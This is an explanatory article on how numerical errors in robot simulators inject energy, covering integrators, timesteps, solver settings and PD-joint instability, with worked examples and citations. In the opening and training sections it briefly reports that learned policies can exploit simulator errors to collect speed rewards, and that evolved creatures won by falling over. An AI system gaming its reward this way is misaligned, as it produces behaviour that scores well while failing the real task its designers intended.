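# How numerical errors in robot simulators create energy, and how learned policies exploit them

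## What does a robot simulator compute at each step, and when has it created energy?

A robot simulator computes how a machine and the objects around it would move. Engineers use simulators to test designs and to train the software that controls walking robots and robot arms, because simulated falls do no damage and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. The simulator stores the position and velocity of every body and updates them in small steps of simulated time. At each step, it only approximates the effects of contacts and joints. A real body speeds up only when it gets energy from a motor, a push or a store, such as the potential energy it has from its height. Numerical errors can also make a simulated body speed up. It may then vibrate across the floor or fly apart, and a learning algorithm rewarded for speed or height can come to rely on the error.

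Most robot simulators, including Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and Drake, use methods developed for computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Large time steps can produce unphysical artifacts, while small ones make the simulation slow (Kurtz and Castro, 2025, *CENIC*).

### One timestep of a legged robot

Take a four-legged robot of 12 kg standing on flat ground, in a simulator that updates 200 times per simulated second. Each update covers 5 milliseconds of simulated time, and this length is the timestep, written h. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of that engine's documentation on its mathematics, divides one update into 26 stages. In outline they come down to five:

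1. **Read the state.** The engine takes the positions and velocities of the trunk and joints, checks them for impossible values and works out where every limb is in space.
2. **Detect contacts.** It looks for pairs of shapes that touch or overlap, here the four feet and the ground.
3. **Compute the known forces.** These are gravity, the effects of limbs swinging on other limbs, any springs and dampers in the joints, and the motor torques.
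4. **Solve the constraints.** The engine looks for the forces that keep the feet out of the ground and the joints within their limits.
5. **Update.** The total force gives accelerations, and the integrator turns these into the next velocities and positions.

A constraint is a condition that the simulator must enforce, such as a joint staying together or two bodies not overlapping. In one timestep, gravity alone would give the standing robot a downward speed of about 0.05 m/s and sink it a quarter of a millimetre into the floor. To prevent that, the four feet must together carry 118 N, or roughly 29 N each if they share the load evenly. The simulator has to compute these forces because the stored state doesn't contain them. They depend on the motors and on the motion of the whole body, and the force on one foot changes the force required at the other three.

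In symbols, MuJoCo's equation of motion is

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

where a stands for the accelerations, M for the masses and inertias, c for gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, τ for the motor torques and other applied forces, and f for the constraint forces. The matrix Jᵀ converts f into forces on the joints. Everything except a and f follows directly from the state and the motor commands. The constraint solver is the routine that finds f. It usually does so in repeated passes, called solver iterations, each of which reduces the remaining error. For typical robot models, MuJoCo's developers found that ten sweeps of one common method gave a result practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum.

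Engines differ in the order of these steps. According to the *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another robotics engine, its default loop computes accelerations, updates the velocities, corrects them with impulses (forces multiplied by the time for which they act) to satisfy the constraints, and only then moves the bodies. In both engines, error can enter through the length of the timestep or the approximate solution of the constraints. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) likewise identifies the timestep and the solver's stopping criterion as the numerical settings that can affect a simulator's accuracy.

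### Control steps, substeps and training by trial and error

A robot's policy, the learned rule that maps its sensor readings to motor commands, runs less often than the physics. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the simulator runs at 200 Hz and the policy, a small neural network, runs at 50 Hz. Every 20 milliseconds, an interval called a control step, the policy sets 12 target positions, one for each motorised joint. A PD controller then drives the joints toward those targets over four timesteps of 5 milliseconds, applying a torque that grows with the position error and shrinks with velocity. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) also uses a 50 Hz policy, with four timesteps per control step for three of its robots and ten timesteps of 2 milliseconds for the fourth.

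Some engines divide each timestep into equal substeps. The introductory tutorial for Newton, an engine that runs on graphics processors, splits a step of 1/60 second into ten substeps of about 1.7 milliseconds and repeats both the collision search and the solve in each. The term is used loosely, and mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* uses "substep" for the ordinary timesteps inside a control step.

In reinforcement learning, a policy starts with more or less random movements and improves by trial and error. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of this process in a framework built on MuJoCo. The policy acts, the physics runs for several timesteps, and the program checks whether the attempt must end, then computes a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. It then resets the robots whose attempts have ended and passes new observations to the policy. For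 a walking task, those observations include joint positions and velocities and the commanded speed. The reward rises when the robot tracks that speed and falls when, for example, its feet slip. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's network to make high-reward actions more likely. The speed reward depends on the simulated velocity, whatever caused it, so a numerical error that moves the trunk forward at the commanded speed gives the same speed reward as a good stride.

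### The energy balance

To find out whether a simulator has created energy, one can keep accounts. Mechanical energy is kinetic energy, the energy of motion, plus potential energy, which is stored in height or in a compressed spring. Over any stretch of time, physics requires that

change in kinetic and potential energy = work by motors and outside forces − losses to friction and damping

A motor's work is its torque times the angle through which the joint turns, and it is negative when the motor brakes. Whatever is left after subtracting the right side from the left is the remainder. Gu and Yan (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Closure*, write it as a formula, with friction among the forces that do work:

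r(t) = E(t) − E(t₀) − ∫ Q·q̇ dt

E is the mechanical energy, Q combines the motor, external and friction forces, and q̇ is the velocity. The energy balance relating them is used to judge motion predicted by neural networks, but it applies equally to a physics engine.

Suppose the 12 kg robot goes from rest to 2 m/s on level ground and ends in the same posture. Its kinetic energy has risen by 24 J. If the motors did 40 J of work and friction and damping removed 20 J, the robot should have gained only 20 J. No motor or outside force supplied the remaining 4 J. A positive remainder like this is an energy injection. It can also occur while the robot slows down. If the robot should have lost 20 J but lost only 15 J, the simulator has added 5 J. A negative remainder means that the simulator has lost energy, which is also an error but tends to damp the motion.

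The energy balance has a small error of its own, because a program samples power at separate moments and has to estimate it in between. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) analyzes this error for a motor-driven system with damping. If the program samples power only at the start of each step, the error per step shrinks with h², so halving the timestep h cuts it to a quarter. Averaging the power at the start and the end makes the error shrink with h³, so halving h cuts it to an eighth. A remainder in the energy balance must be clearly larger than this error before it counts as evidence that the simulator injected energy.

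### Slow gain, sudden launch and divergence

False energy can build up through small errors at each timestep. If a simulator adds 0.1% to a body's energy every 5 ms, the energy is 22% too high after one simulated second and more than seven times its correct value after ten. Real drift can be much smaller. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured it on Acrobot, a standard training task with a two-link pendulum. At the default step of 0.2 seconds, the energy drifted by about 0.36%, and at 0.05 seconds the drift was roughly 850 times smaller. They report the size of the drift but not its direction, so their result shows that the error depends on step length, but not that Acrobot gains energy.

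When a simulator suddenly launches an object, the whole energy error occurs in one update. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms timestep, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot touched it. Gravity can add only 0.04 m/s in that time. The can weighs 10 g in this benchmark, so the false energy is only 2.4 J, but that would be enough to throw the can almost 25 m straight up. The jump happens between two camera frames, so a video shows the can in flight but not what launched it.

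Divergence occurs when an error compounds until velocities become enormous or are no longer valid numbers. If a speed of 1 m/s doubles at every timestep, it exceeds the largest value that a standard 32-bit number can hold after 128 steps, or 0.64 seconds at 200 Hz. The computer then stores "infinity" or "not a number", and any calculation that uses these values is likely to produce an invalid result too. The maintainers of mjlab describe how such values spread from the physics into the policy network and crash the training run. MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations for invalid or unacceptably large values at every step, and resets the simulation with a warning if it finds any.

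A reset keeps training going but doesn't fix the cause of the divergence. The mjlab maintainers call their own version a band-aid, because if the numbers break down exactly when the robot grasps an object, the policy will never learn to grasp. Software can at least detect divergence. A slow energy gain or a launch often leaves ordinary finite numbers, so the simulator continues the episode and computes the reward as usual, without a warning. That makes these errors more useful to a policy trained to maximize reward.

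Fast motion alone doesn't show that a simulator has created energy, because a body may be converting energy it already had. When a pole 2 m tall topples about its foot, its tip lands at 7.7 m/s, while a stone dropped from the same height lands at only 6.3 m/s. The pole has still gained no energy, since all of its kinetic energy came from its centre falling 1 m. Virtual creatures evolved for speed have won by growing tall and falling over, which exploits a badly chosen reward and needs no numerical error. Zhou and colleagues allow for such cases when they search recordings for launches. They compare an object's peak speed with the free-fall speed for the height it has lost, and keep the event only if the ratio is above 1.5. They also discard motion that the robot passes on through another object, as when its base shoves a basket of bread across the floor, because that energy came from the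 motors.

A mistake in the model can also add energy. MuJoCo lets users define their own damping curves and does not check the signs of the coefficients. With the wrong sign, a damper pushes in the direction of motion and adds energy. A shorter timestep will not remove this energy, because it comes from the model and not from numerical error.

### Why training uses coarse steps

Small timesteps and more solver iterations would shrink most of the numerical errors, but they add computation, and a policy needs a lot of practice. The legged-robot training in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and collected 1.966 billion samples, one per control step. That is about 455 days of simulated walking, or nearly 8 billion timesteps of 5 ms each. Using 1 ms timesteps would raise the count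 to 39 billion.

Graphics processors have made such numbers routine. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which presents NVIDIA's training framework, reports that the framework's predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training times from days to hours. In the tests of *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a humanoid with a very simple collision model and only two solver iterations reached 340,000 control steps per second. At that rate, 1.966 billion samples would take a little over an hour and a half. If every step took five times as long, the same run would take about eight hours, and researchers often repeat a run many times while they adjust the reward. MuJoCo's developers argue that no simulator can ever be fast enough for an optimiser, because any time saved is used for more samples.

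People tune the timestep and the number of solver iterations for each task. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) lists timesteps of 3 to 10 ms and one to four solver iterations for a set of small control tasks. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, *LocoMuJoCo* gives three iterations in MuJoCo Playground and ten in mjlab. These counts are only a rough guide to accuracy, since one iteration of an elaborate solver can achieve more than many iterations of a simple one.

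The problems caused by a coarse timestep can also outweigh the computing time it saves. In a *GS-Playground* (2026) comparison on a four-legged robot, Isaac Lab ran faster with a single timestep per control step, but the policy never reached a competitive reward. DART's developers warn that many motor gains that are stable at a timestep of 1/1000 second will be unstable at 1/60 second.

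## Why does the integration rule itself add or remove energy?

An integrator can get the energy wrong even with no contacts, joints or motors in the scene. A mass on a frictionless spring is enough to show it. Let the mass be 1 kg and the spring's stiffness 100 N/m. The spring gives the mass an acceleration of −ω²x, where x is the displacement and ω, the natural frequency, is 10 rad/s, so one oscillation takes 0.63 seconds. The energy is

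E = ½m(v² + ω²x²)

Pulling the mass out by 0.1 m stores 0.5 J. After release, nothing adds or removes energy, so the total should stay at 0.5 J.

### Three versions of Euler's rule

The three simplest integrators all add h times a rate of change to the old value. They differ in the moment at which they take the rate. With a prime for values at the end of the step, they are:

- **Explicit Euler:** v′ = v − hω²x, x′ = x + hv
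- **Semi-implicit Euler:** v′ = v − hω²x, x′ = x + hv′
- **Implicit Euler:** v′ = v − hω²x′, x′ = x + hv′

The first two need only values the program already has. Implicit Euler has unknowns on both sides of its equations. For the spring, we can solve them by hand to get x′ = (x + hv)/(1 + h²ω²) and v′ = (v − hω²x)/(1 + h²ω²), but for a robot the program must solve a system of equations at every step.

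In the first step of explicit Euler from rest, with h = 0.01 s, the acceleration is −10 m/s², so the new velocity is −0.1 m/s. The position doesn't change, because the rule updates it with the old velocity, which was zero. The mass now has 0.005 J of kinetic energy while the spring still stores its full 0.5 J, so the total energy has risen by 1%.

The same thing happens at every later step, wherever the mass is. Squaring and adding the two explicit formulas gives

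v′² + ω²x′² = (v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

because the two cross terms, −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, cancel. Explicit Euler therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)² every time. There is a simple picture of this. On a graph with ωx along one axis and v along the other, the true motion is a circle whose squared radius is proportional to the energy. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent, and a tangent always ends outside the circle.

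Rearranging the implicit Euler formulas gives v = v′ + hω²x′ and x = x′ − hv′. This is an explicit Euler step from the new state back to the old one, so the old energy equals the new energy multiplied by 1 + (hω)². Each implicit step therefore divides the energy by that factor.

At h = 0.01 s, hω is 0.1 and the factor is 1.01. After 100 steps, or one second, explicit Euler has multiplied the energy by 2.7 and implicit Euler has cut it to 37%. After ten seconds, the spring simulated with explicit Euler has almost 21,000 times its original energy and swings about 14 m to each side. Reducing the timestep to 0.001 s makes the gain per step 100 times smaller but requires ten times as many steps, so the energy still grows by about 10% per second. At 0.005 s, a common timestep in legged-robot training, it would grow by 65% per second.

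Gravity alone produces the same error. Lynch (2023), in *Visceral Experience of Numerical Error*, describes a small home-made physics engine in which a ball bounced higher and higher. The cause was an explicit Euler update, not the collision code. Under constant gravity g, that rule adds ½mg²h² of energy at every step, whichever way the ball is moving. For a 1 kg ball and h = 0.01 s, this adds 0.48 J per second, enough to lift the ball 5 cm each second.

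Lynch fixed the ball's energy error by moving it with the average of the old and new velocities, which is exact when the acceleration is constant. On the spring, the same update still multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)²/2 per step on average, or by 1.65 in a second at h = 0.01 s. It can therefore also add energy to a robot's springs and servos.

### What semi-implicit Euler conserves

Semi-implicit Euler costs no more than explicit Euler. MuJoCo's developers call it strictly better and leave the explicit version out. On the spring it conserves the following quantity exactly:

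Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

The proof takes a few substitutions. After one step, Q′ = v′² + ω²x′(x′ − hv′). The position rule says that x′ − hv′ is x, so

Q′ = v′² + ω²x′x = v′² + ω²x(x + hv′) = v′(v′ + hω²x) + ω²x²

The velocity rule is v′ = v − hω²x, so v′ + hω²x equals v and the expression reduces to v′v + ω²x². Substituting v − hω²x for v′ then gives v² − hω²xv + ω²x², which is Q.

The first two terms of Q, multiplied by m/2, give the true energy. At hω = 0.1, the third term is at most 5% of their sum, positive or negative, because the magnitude of ωxv never exceeds half of v² + ω²x². Since Q never changes, the energy can only oscillate. A simulation that starts from rest at 0.5 J stays between 0.476 and 0.526 J, however long it runs.

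Much of even this 5% variation arises because the energy is computed from a position and a velocity that belong to different times. *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) writes the same two formulas with positions at whole timesteps and velocities at half timesteps. In this form, the stored velocity belongs to a moment half a timestep before the stored position. Averaging the velocities before and after each position reduces the variation in computed energy to 0.25%.

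All this holds while hω is below 2. In that range the points with a given Q form an ellipse, so x and v stay bounded. At hω = 2, Q becomes (v − ωx)², and x and v can grow together without changing it. For this spring the limit is h = 0.2 s, or about three steps per oscillation. At 0.21 s, each step soon multiplies the energy by about 3.5. MuJoCo's documentation gives the limit as roughly 2/ω_max, where ω_max is the model's highest natural frequency, so a single part that oscillates quickly restricts the timestep for the entire robot.

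The simulated motion can be wrong even when the energy is correct. At h = 0.01 s the simulated spring oscillates 0.04% too fast, so after about 25 minutes it is one full oscillation ahead of the real one.

### What "symplectic" means

Semi-implicit Euler is also called symplectic Euler. On a plot of the spring's momentum against its position, a small patch of points represents slightly different ways to start the spring. The exact motion carries the patch around and, for more complicated forces, distorts it, but its area stays the same. An integrator is symplectic if it also preserves this area. With several moving parts, it must preserve a sum of such areas, one for each position and its momentum.

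Explicit Euler increases the patch's area by 1% per step at hω = 0.1, and implicit Euler shrinks it. Semi-implicit Euler updates velocity first, which shifts each point vertically by an amount that depends only on its position. It then updates position, which shifts each point horizontally by an amount that depends only on its new velocity. Each shift changes the patch's shape but not its area, like pushing a deck of cards sideways.

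An integrator can preserve area without preserving energy. Beyond hω = 2, semi-implicit Euler still preserves area, but it stretches the patch in one direction and squeezes it in another, and the energy grows without bound. The link to energy comes from what Hairer and colleagues call backward error analysis, which looks for a slightly different physical system whose exact motion passes through the computed points. If the integrator is symplectic, this altered system conserves its own energy, which is close to the true energy. For the spring, that conserved energy is Q.

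In general the altered system fits only approximately, but the fit can be extremely good. For the Störmer–Verlet method, a close relative of semi-implicit Euler that is standard in molecular simulation, Hairer and colleagues prove that the energy error stays below

Ch² + C_N hᴺt

for times t up to h⁻ᴺ, where N can be any positive whole number. The first term doesn't grow with time, and the second grows very slowly when h is small.

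*Examples and Numerical Experiments*, a textbook chapter on numerical integration, simulates a planet on an elliptical orbit using 400,000 steps of explicit Euler and 4,000 steps of symplectic Euler, each a hundred times longer. The explicit Euler orbit spirals outwards. The symplectic Euler orbit is a distorted ellipse that slowly turns, but its energy error stays bounded.

### Where the guarantee weakens

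The theorem assumes a constant timestep and forces that come from a smooth potential energy. A robot simulation breaks both assumptions, often many times a second.

**Contacts** switch forces on and off abruptly. Suppose a ball falls from 1 m onto a floor that exactly reverses its velocity, and semi-implicit Euler moves it with h = 0.01 s. In free flight the ball loses ½mg²h² of energy per step, the same amount it would gain with explicit Euler. In an oscillating spring, later parts of the swing make up for such losses, but here the ball bounces before that can happen. It returns to the floor 0.1 m/s slower than it left and so loses about 4.4% of its energy per bounce. With explicit Euler it would return 0.1 m/s faster and gain about as much. The integrator conserves its altered energy during each flight, but the altered energy depends on the direction of motion, which the bounce reverses.

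Motors do work, so the true energy isn't constant and the theorem doesn't apply. It doesn't cover friction or damping either, because they depend on velocity. A servo that acts like a stiff spring can also push hω towards the stability limit. Hairer and colleagues note that even well below that limit, backward error analysis no longer applies when h times the highest frequency isn't small, and they give values around ½ as routine in molecular simulation.

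**Changing the timestep** alters the conserved quantity Q, because Q depends on the timestep h. Suppose a program uses 10 ms steps while the mass passes through the middle of its swing and 5 ms steps near the turning points, switching where kinetic and spring energy are equal. Each stretch conserves its own Q, but the true energy rises by about 5% every half-swing. If the two step lengths are swapped, it falls by about 5% instead. Either timestep would be safe if the program used it throughout.

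Unlike the mass on a spring, a robot's inertia changes with its pose. The inertia that a shoulder motor has to move, for example, depends on whether the elbow is bent. The symplectic form of Euler's rule then has the new velocity on both sides of its first equation, so the program must solve for it. Most engines use a rule that takes less computation because it skips this step, but that rule is no longer symplectic. MuJoCo's documentation includes a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under the engine's standard Euler integrator. With an integrator that treats velocity-dependent forces implicitly, the same pendulum loses energy instead. A limit on energy growth that holds exactly for a spring may therefore not hold for a chain of links, even without contacts.

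### Runge-Kutta, and why higher order isn't stability

The order of an integrator describes how fast its error shrinks with the timestep. All three Euler rules are first-order, so halving the timestep h roughly halves the error over a fixed stretch of time. With the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, or RK4, halving h cuts the error to about a sixteenth. RK4 computes the acceleration four times per step, once at the start, twice near the middle and once at the end, and advances the state with a weighted average.

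For the spring, one RK4 step multiplies the energy by

1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576

When hω is small, the last term is negligible and the method loses about (hω)⁶/72 of the energy per step. With h = 0.01 s, that is 14 parts in a billion per step, or 0.5% after an hour of simulated time. With h = 0.1 s, it loses 11.5% in one simulated second. The last two terms cancel when (hω)² = 8, so the method gains energy when hω exceeds 2.83. At h = 0.3 s, each step multiplies the energy by about 2.3.

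RK4 is far more accurate than semi-implicit Euler at small steps, but its stability limit is only 41% higher, and each step needs four acceleration evaluations instead of one. With the same number of evaluations, semi-implicit Euler can cover almost three times as much simulated time when both methods run at their stability limits.

Order and stability are separate properties, which is even clearer when comparing two second-order methods. Heun's method averages the acceleration at the start of the step with an estimate for the end. It multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (hω)⁴/4 at each step, so the spring gains energy however small the timestep is. The implicit midpoint rule, also second-order, evaluates velocity and acceleration halfway between the old and new states and conserves the spring's energy exactly.

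| Integrator | Order | Energy factor per step on the spring | Energy after 1 s at h = 0.01 s | Gains energy without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | 1 + (hω)² | 2.70 times | at any timestep |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 1 | oscillates around 1 | within about 5% | from hω = 2 |
| Implicit Euler | 1 | 1/(1 + (hω)²) | 0.37 times | never |
| Heun | 2 | 1 + (hω)⁴/4 | 1.0025 times | at any timestep |
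| Implicit midpoint | 2 | exactly 1 | unchanged | never |
| RK4 | 4 | 1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576 | 0.9999986 times | above hω = 2.83 |

Hairer and colleagues simulated the planetary orbit with Störmer–Verlet and with another second-order method, Runge's explicit midpoint rule. The first step of the two is identical and the next few are very similar, so a short test would not have distinguished them, but over longer times Runge's method deteriorates badly.

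RK4 can still be a good choice for a nearly frictionless mechanism. MuJoCo's developers found that it outperformed their single-step integrators on energy-conserving systems, even when those used a timestep four times shorter to equalise computation. The complicated pendulum that diverges under Euler conserves energy well under RK4. For strongly damped systems, an implicit integrator can be much more stable than RK4.

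### Variational integrators

Semi-implicit Euler loses its symplectic property on a robot with pose-dependent inertia, but variational integrators keep it because of how they are derived. The usual way to derive an integrator is to write down the equations of motion and then divide time into steps. The derivation of a variational integrator starts instead with the action, which is kinetic minus potential energy integrated over time. By the principle of least action, small changes to the true path between a fixed start and end leave the action unchanged to first order, and the true path usually minimizes the action. The derivation divides the action into time steps and applies this principle to the resulting sum.

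For the spring, the simplest version of the sum is

S = Σ h[½m((xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/h)² − ½mω²xₖ²]

Now move one position xₖ slightly and require that S not change. Writing vₖ for (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/h, this gives

vₖ = vₖ₋₁ − hω²xₖ, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hvₖ

which is semi-implicit Euler again. If one approximates the action at the midpoint of each step instead, the result is the implicit midpoint rule, as *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) notes. The midpoint rule is itself a member of the Runge-Kutta family, so the energy problems of RK4 and Heun don't apply to every Runge-Kutta method.

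On a jointed robot, the corresponding equation can't be solved directly. *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that guesses the next pose, computes the impulse by which the guess violates the equation, and corrects the pose until that impulse is close to zero. Older methods of this kind became very slow as robots gained joints, but this method's computation grows only in proportion to the number of joints. It evaluated the equation 15 times faster than the previous best method for 10 joint motions and 32 times faster for 100.

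Brüdigam and Manchester (2020), in *Linear-Time Variational Integrators in Maximal Coordinates*, simulated a double pendulum for 60 minutes with a timestep of 10 ms, or 360,000 steps. The energy stayed constant with their variational integrator, although it was only first-order. With the second-order Heun method, the energy error grew substantially. By the spring formula, Heun would multiply a spring's energy by about 8,000 in the same hour at hω = 0.1.

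In *Dojo*, which presents a physics engine built around a variational integrator, Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) compared the engine with MuJoCo on a full humanoid. They let the humanoid float freely without gravity, contacts, joint limits, springs or damping, moved its joints at random for one second, then tracked its energy for 100 seconds, using timesteps from 1 to 100 ms. The energy drifted at every timestep in MuJoCo but only oscillated in Dojo, with smaller oscillations at shorter timesteps. Dojo also kept momentum constant to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Dojo's developers designed this comparison, but the result fits the theory, since a humanoid has the pose-dependent inertia that the low-compute Euler rule handles badly.

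Energy error in a variational integrator still depends on the timestep, so Lee and colleagues' description of energy behaviour as decoupled from step size is too strong. In *Simpson variational integrator for nonlinear systems* (2025), the largest energy error for a double pendulum under the implicit midpoint rule falls from 7.61 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ and then to 5.35 × 10⁻⁵ as the timestep shrinks, almost in proportion to the square of the timestep. The length of the run hardly affects the error. In a run of a different length, the corresponding errors go from 8.31 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.78 × 10⁻⁵.

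A variational integrator preserves real vibrations that implicit Euler damps out. *A General Lie-Group Framework for Continuum Soft Robot Modeling* (2026) compares the two on a soft rod that is fixed at one end, starts bent by a 10 N force, and then oscillates in a motion that should conserve energy. The variational integrator keeps the size of the swing nearly constant, with slight fluctuations in energy, while implicit Euler with a 10 ms timestep makes the swing die away. A researcher who saw only the implicit Euler result might well attribute the decay to the material.

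These tests all concern smooth motion, and none measures energy through repeated impacts. *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (2023) extends the approach to contacts, friction, motors and dampers, and Dojo also handles contacts. But symplectic integration alone does not guarantee the right energy after a collision, for the same reason that the bouncing ball lost energy.

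An integrator can also enforce the right energy at every step by treating the timestep as an extra unknown. *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018) uses this approach, including for a damped oscillator, where the timestep has to grow steadily as the motion dies down. Changing the timestep, otherwise a source of error, here controls the energy, but the equations become more sensitive to small numerical errors as the timestep shrinks. Users also have to trade accurate energy against an accurate path when they choose the first timestep.

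## Why do stiff motors and fast spins make a simulation blow up?

Even a robot with no springs in its design has springs in its simulation, because a joint under a PD controller behaves like one. The controller's torque is

τ = −k(q − q̄) − dv

where q is the joint angle, q̄ the target angle, v the joint's angular velocity, k the stiffness and d the damping. The first term acts as a spring and the second as a damper. If the joint moves an inertia I, its natural frequency is ω = √(k/I). The limit hω < 2 for an undamped spring therefore applies to motors as well. Damping changes that limit, sometimes for the worse.

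### One joint, worked through

A forearm 30 cm long that weighs 330 g has an inertia I of about 0.01 kg m² around the elbow. A motor with a stiffness k of 100 N m/rad pushes back with 1.7 N m for each degree of error, which gives the joint a natural frequency of 100 rad/s, or 16 oscillations per second. Critical damping, the smallest amount that stops a joint from oscillating, is 2√(kI), which is 2 N m s/rad here.

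Let e be the error q − q̄, with a fixed target. If the program computes the whole torque from the state at the start of the step, semi-implicit Euler gives

v′ = v − (h/I)(ke + dv), e′ = e + hv′

As the timestep grows, the joint becomes unstable by flipping, which means that its error changes sign at every step. Exactly at the limit the error also keeps its size, so e′ = −e and v′ = −v. The position rule then requires v = 2e/h, and substituting this into the velocity rule gives

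h²k + 2hd = 4I

The joint is stable as long as the left side is smaller than the right. The time step limit is 20 ms without damping (hω = 2) and 8.3 ms with critical damping.

The program can instead use the end-of-step velocity v′ in the damping term. For a single joint this takes only one division:

v′ = (v − hke/I)/(1 + hd/I)

The same substitution gives h²k − 2hd = 4I. The damping term is now subtracted, so damping raises the limit on the time step, to 48 ms. If the program also uses the spring's position at the end of the step, there is no limit on the time step.

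| How the program computes the torque | Longest stable timestep | Behaviour at 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 20 ms | steady oscillation |
| Critical damping, all from the start of the step | 8.3 ms | grows 1.62 times per step |
| Critical damping, damping from the end of the step | 48 ms | shrinks to 0.58 per step |
| Critical damping, all from the end of the step | none | shrinks to 0.5 per step |

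At h = 10 ms with start-of-step damping, the velocity rule becomes v′ = −v − 100e. Suppose the joint starts at rest with a position error e of 0.01 rad. Its velocities after the first ten steps are −1, 1, −2, 3, −5, 8, −13, 21, −34 and 55 rad/s, which are the Fibonacci numbers with alternating signs. The error also alternates in sign and reaches 0.34 rad after the tenth step. Each value is soon about 1.62 times as large as the one before, so every further ten steps multiply the error by about 123. After 0.2 seconds, the computed speed is 6,765 rad/s.

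The damper causes this. At 1 rad/s it produces a torque of 2 N m, which changes the joint's velocity by 2 rad/s when held for the 10 ms step. This reverses the joint's motion without slowing it, and the spring adds a further push. With half the damping, 1 N m s/rad, the damper would cancel the velocity exactly and the joint would come to rest on its target after two steps. At this timestep, any damping above 1.5 N m s/rad makes the joint unstable, so an engineer who adds damping to stop a vibration may make it worse.

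In *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), a policy scales the gains of a simulated character's joints. The paper caps start-of-step damping at I/h, which is 1 N m s/rad for the forearm with a 10 ms step. Below this cap, the damper can slow a joint within one step but can't reverse its motion.

The instability can also be understood as an effect of delay. A torque held for 10 ms is on average based on a state 5 ms old. If δ is that age and a the acceleration, the old velocity is roughly v − δa, so the damping torque is −dv + dδa. The dδa term is proportional to acceleration, so it acts like a reduction in inertia, from I to I − dδ. For the forearm that is 0.01 − 2 × 0.005, or zero. Using the old position similarly reduces the damping by kδ, from 2 to 1.5. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) derives such shifts for PD control at a finite simulation frequency. Because of these shifts, a deliberately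 wrong inertia can make a simulation more faithful.

The undamped spring is also a poor guide to choosing an integrator for a servo. Explicit Euler adds energy to that spring at any timestep, but it keeps the critically damped forearm stable at timesteps up to 20 ms, more than twice the limit for semi-implicit Euler. Catto (2015) mentions in *Numerical Methods* that damping can stabilise explicit Euler, but recommends semi-implicit Euler as the first choice for games.

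### Where the energy comes from

At the start, the forearm's virtual spring stores 0.005 J. Ten steps later, the forearm has 15 J of kinetic energy. A real spring and damper with a fixed target could have released at most 0.005 J.

An energy balance that treats the servo as a motor would not show an energy injection here. In each step, the change in kinetic energy exactly equals the torque times the average velocity times h, so the motor appears to have done the work. A real motor could supply the same energy from its battery. A real joint would also be at the edge of instability if its controller updated the torque only every 10 ms. But real actuators often run at 1 to 10 kHz, according to the advice in NVIDIA's *Tips* on motors whose torque is computed outside the physics engine. The simulated joint gains energy because its controller reacts 10 to 100 times more slowly. The injection shows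 up only if the energy balance counts ½ke² as stored energy and dv² as power lost to damping, as it would for a physical spring and damper.

Motor limits can turn this divergence into a vibration. If the forearm's motor can produce at most 20 N m, the forearm's speed can change by no more than 20 rad/s per step. The swings stop growing, and the joint moves back and forth by about 0.1 rad at roughly 10 rad/s. It repeats this 50 times a second, three times its natural frequency. NVIDIA describes the same symptom in its advice, a visible oscillation faster than the joints' natural frequency, and attributes it to missing rotor inertia or to a physics rate too low for the gains.

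### Light links, high gains and rotor inertia

Small parts are prone to instability because inertia falls quickly with size. A forearm half as long, wide and thick has one eighth of the mass and 1/32 of the inertia. With the same gains and start-of-step damping, its longest stable timestep is 0.31 ms instead of 8.3 ms. Raising the stiffness a hundredfold, while keeping the damping critical, also shortens the limit. It makes the natural frequency ten times higher and cuts the longest stable timestep to a tenth.

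Large mass ratios combine the two problems. A drive that moves a 10 kg body at a natural frequency of 30 rad/s needs a stiffness of 9,000 N/m. If the same drive connects that body to a 100 g foot, the foot oscillates at about 300 rad/s, and the undamped time-step limit drops from 67 ms to 7 ms. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* therefore estimates a drive's natural frequency from the lighter of the two bodies. It also warns that an impulse on a heavy body can produce very large velocities when it reaches a light one.

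Many simple robot models omit the inertia of the motor's rotor. The rotor spins N times faster than the joint it drives, where N is the gear ratio, and it adds N² times its own inertia at the joint. One factor of N comes from the speed and the other from the torque. A rotor with an inertia of only 0.000025 kg m² behind a 20:1 gearbox adds 0.01 kg m², as much as the whole forearm. Simulators call this added inertia armature.

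With the same gains, adding that much to the forearm raises the start-of-step limit from 8.3 to 14.6 ms, so the joint that diverged at 10 ms becomes stable. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* recommends armature as a possible fix for instability and says that even small values help significantly.

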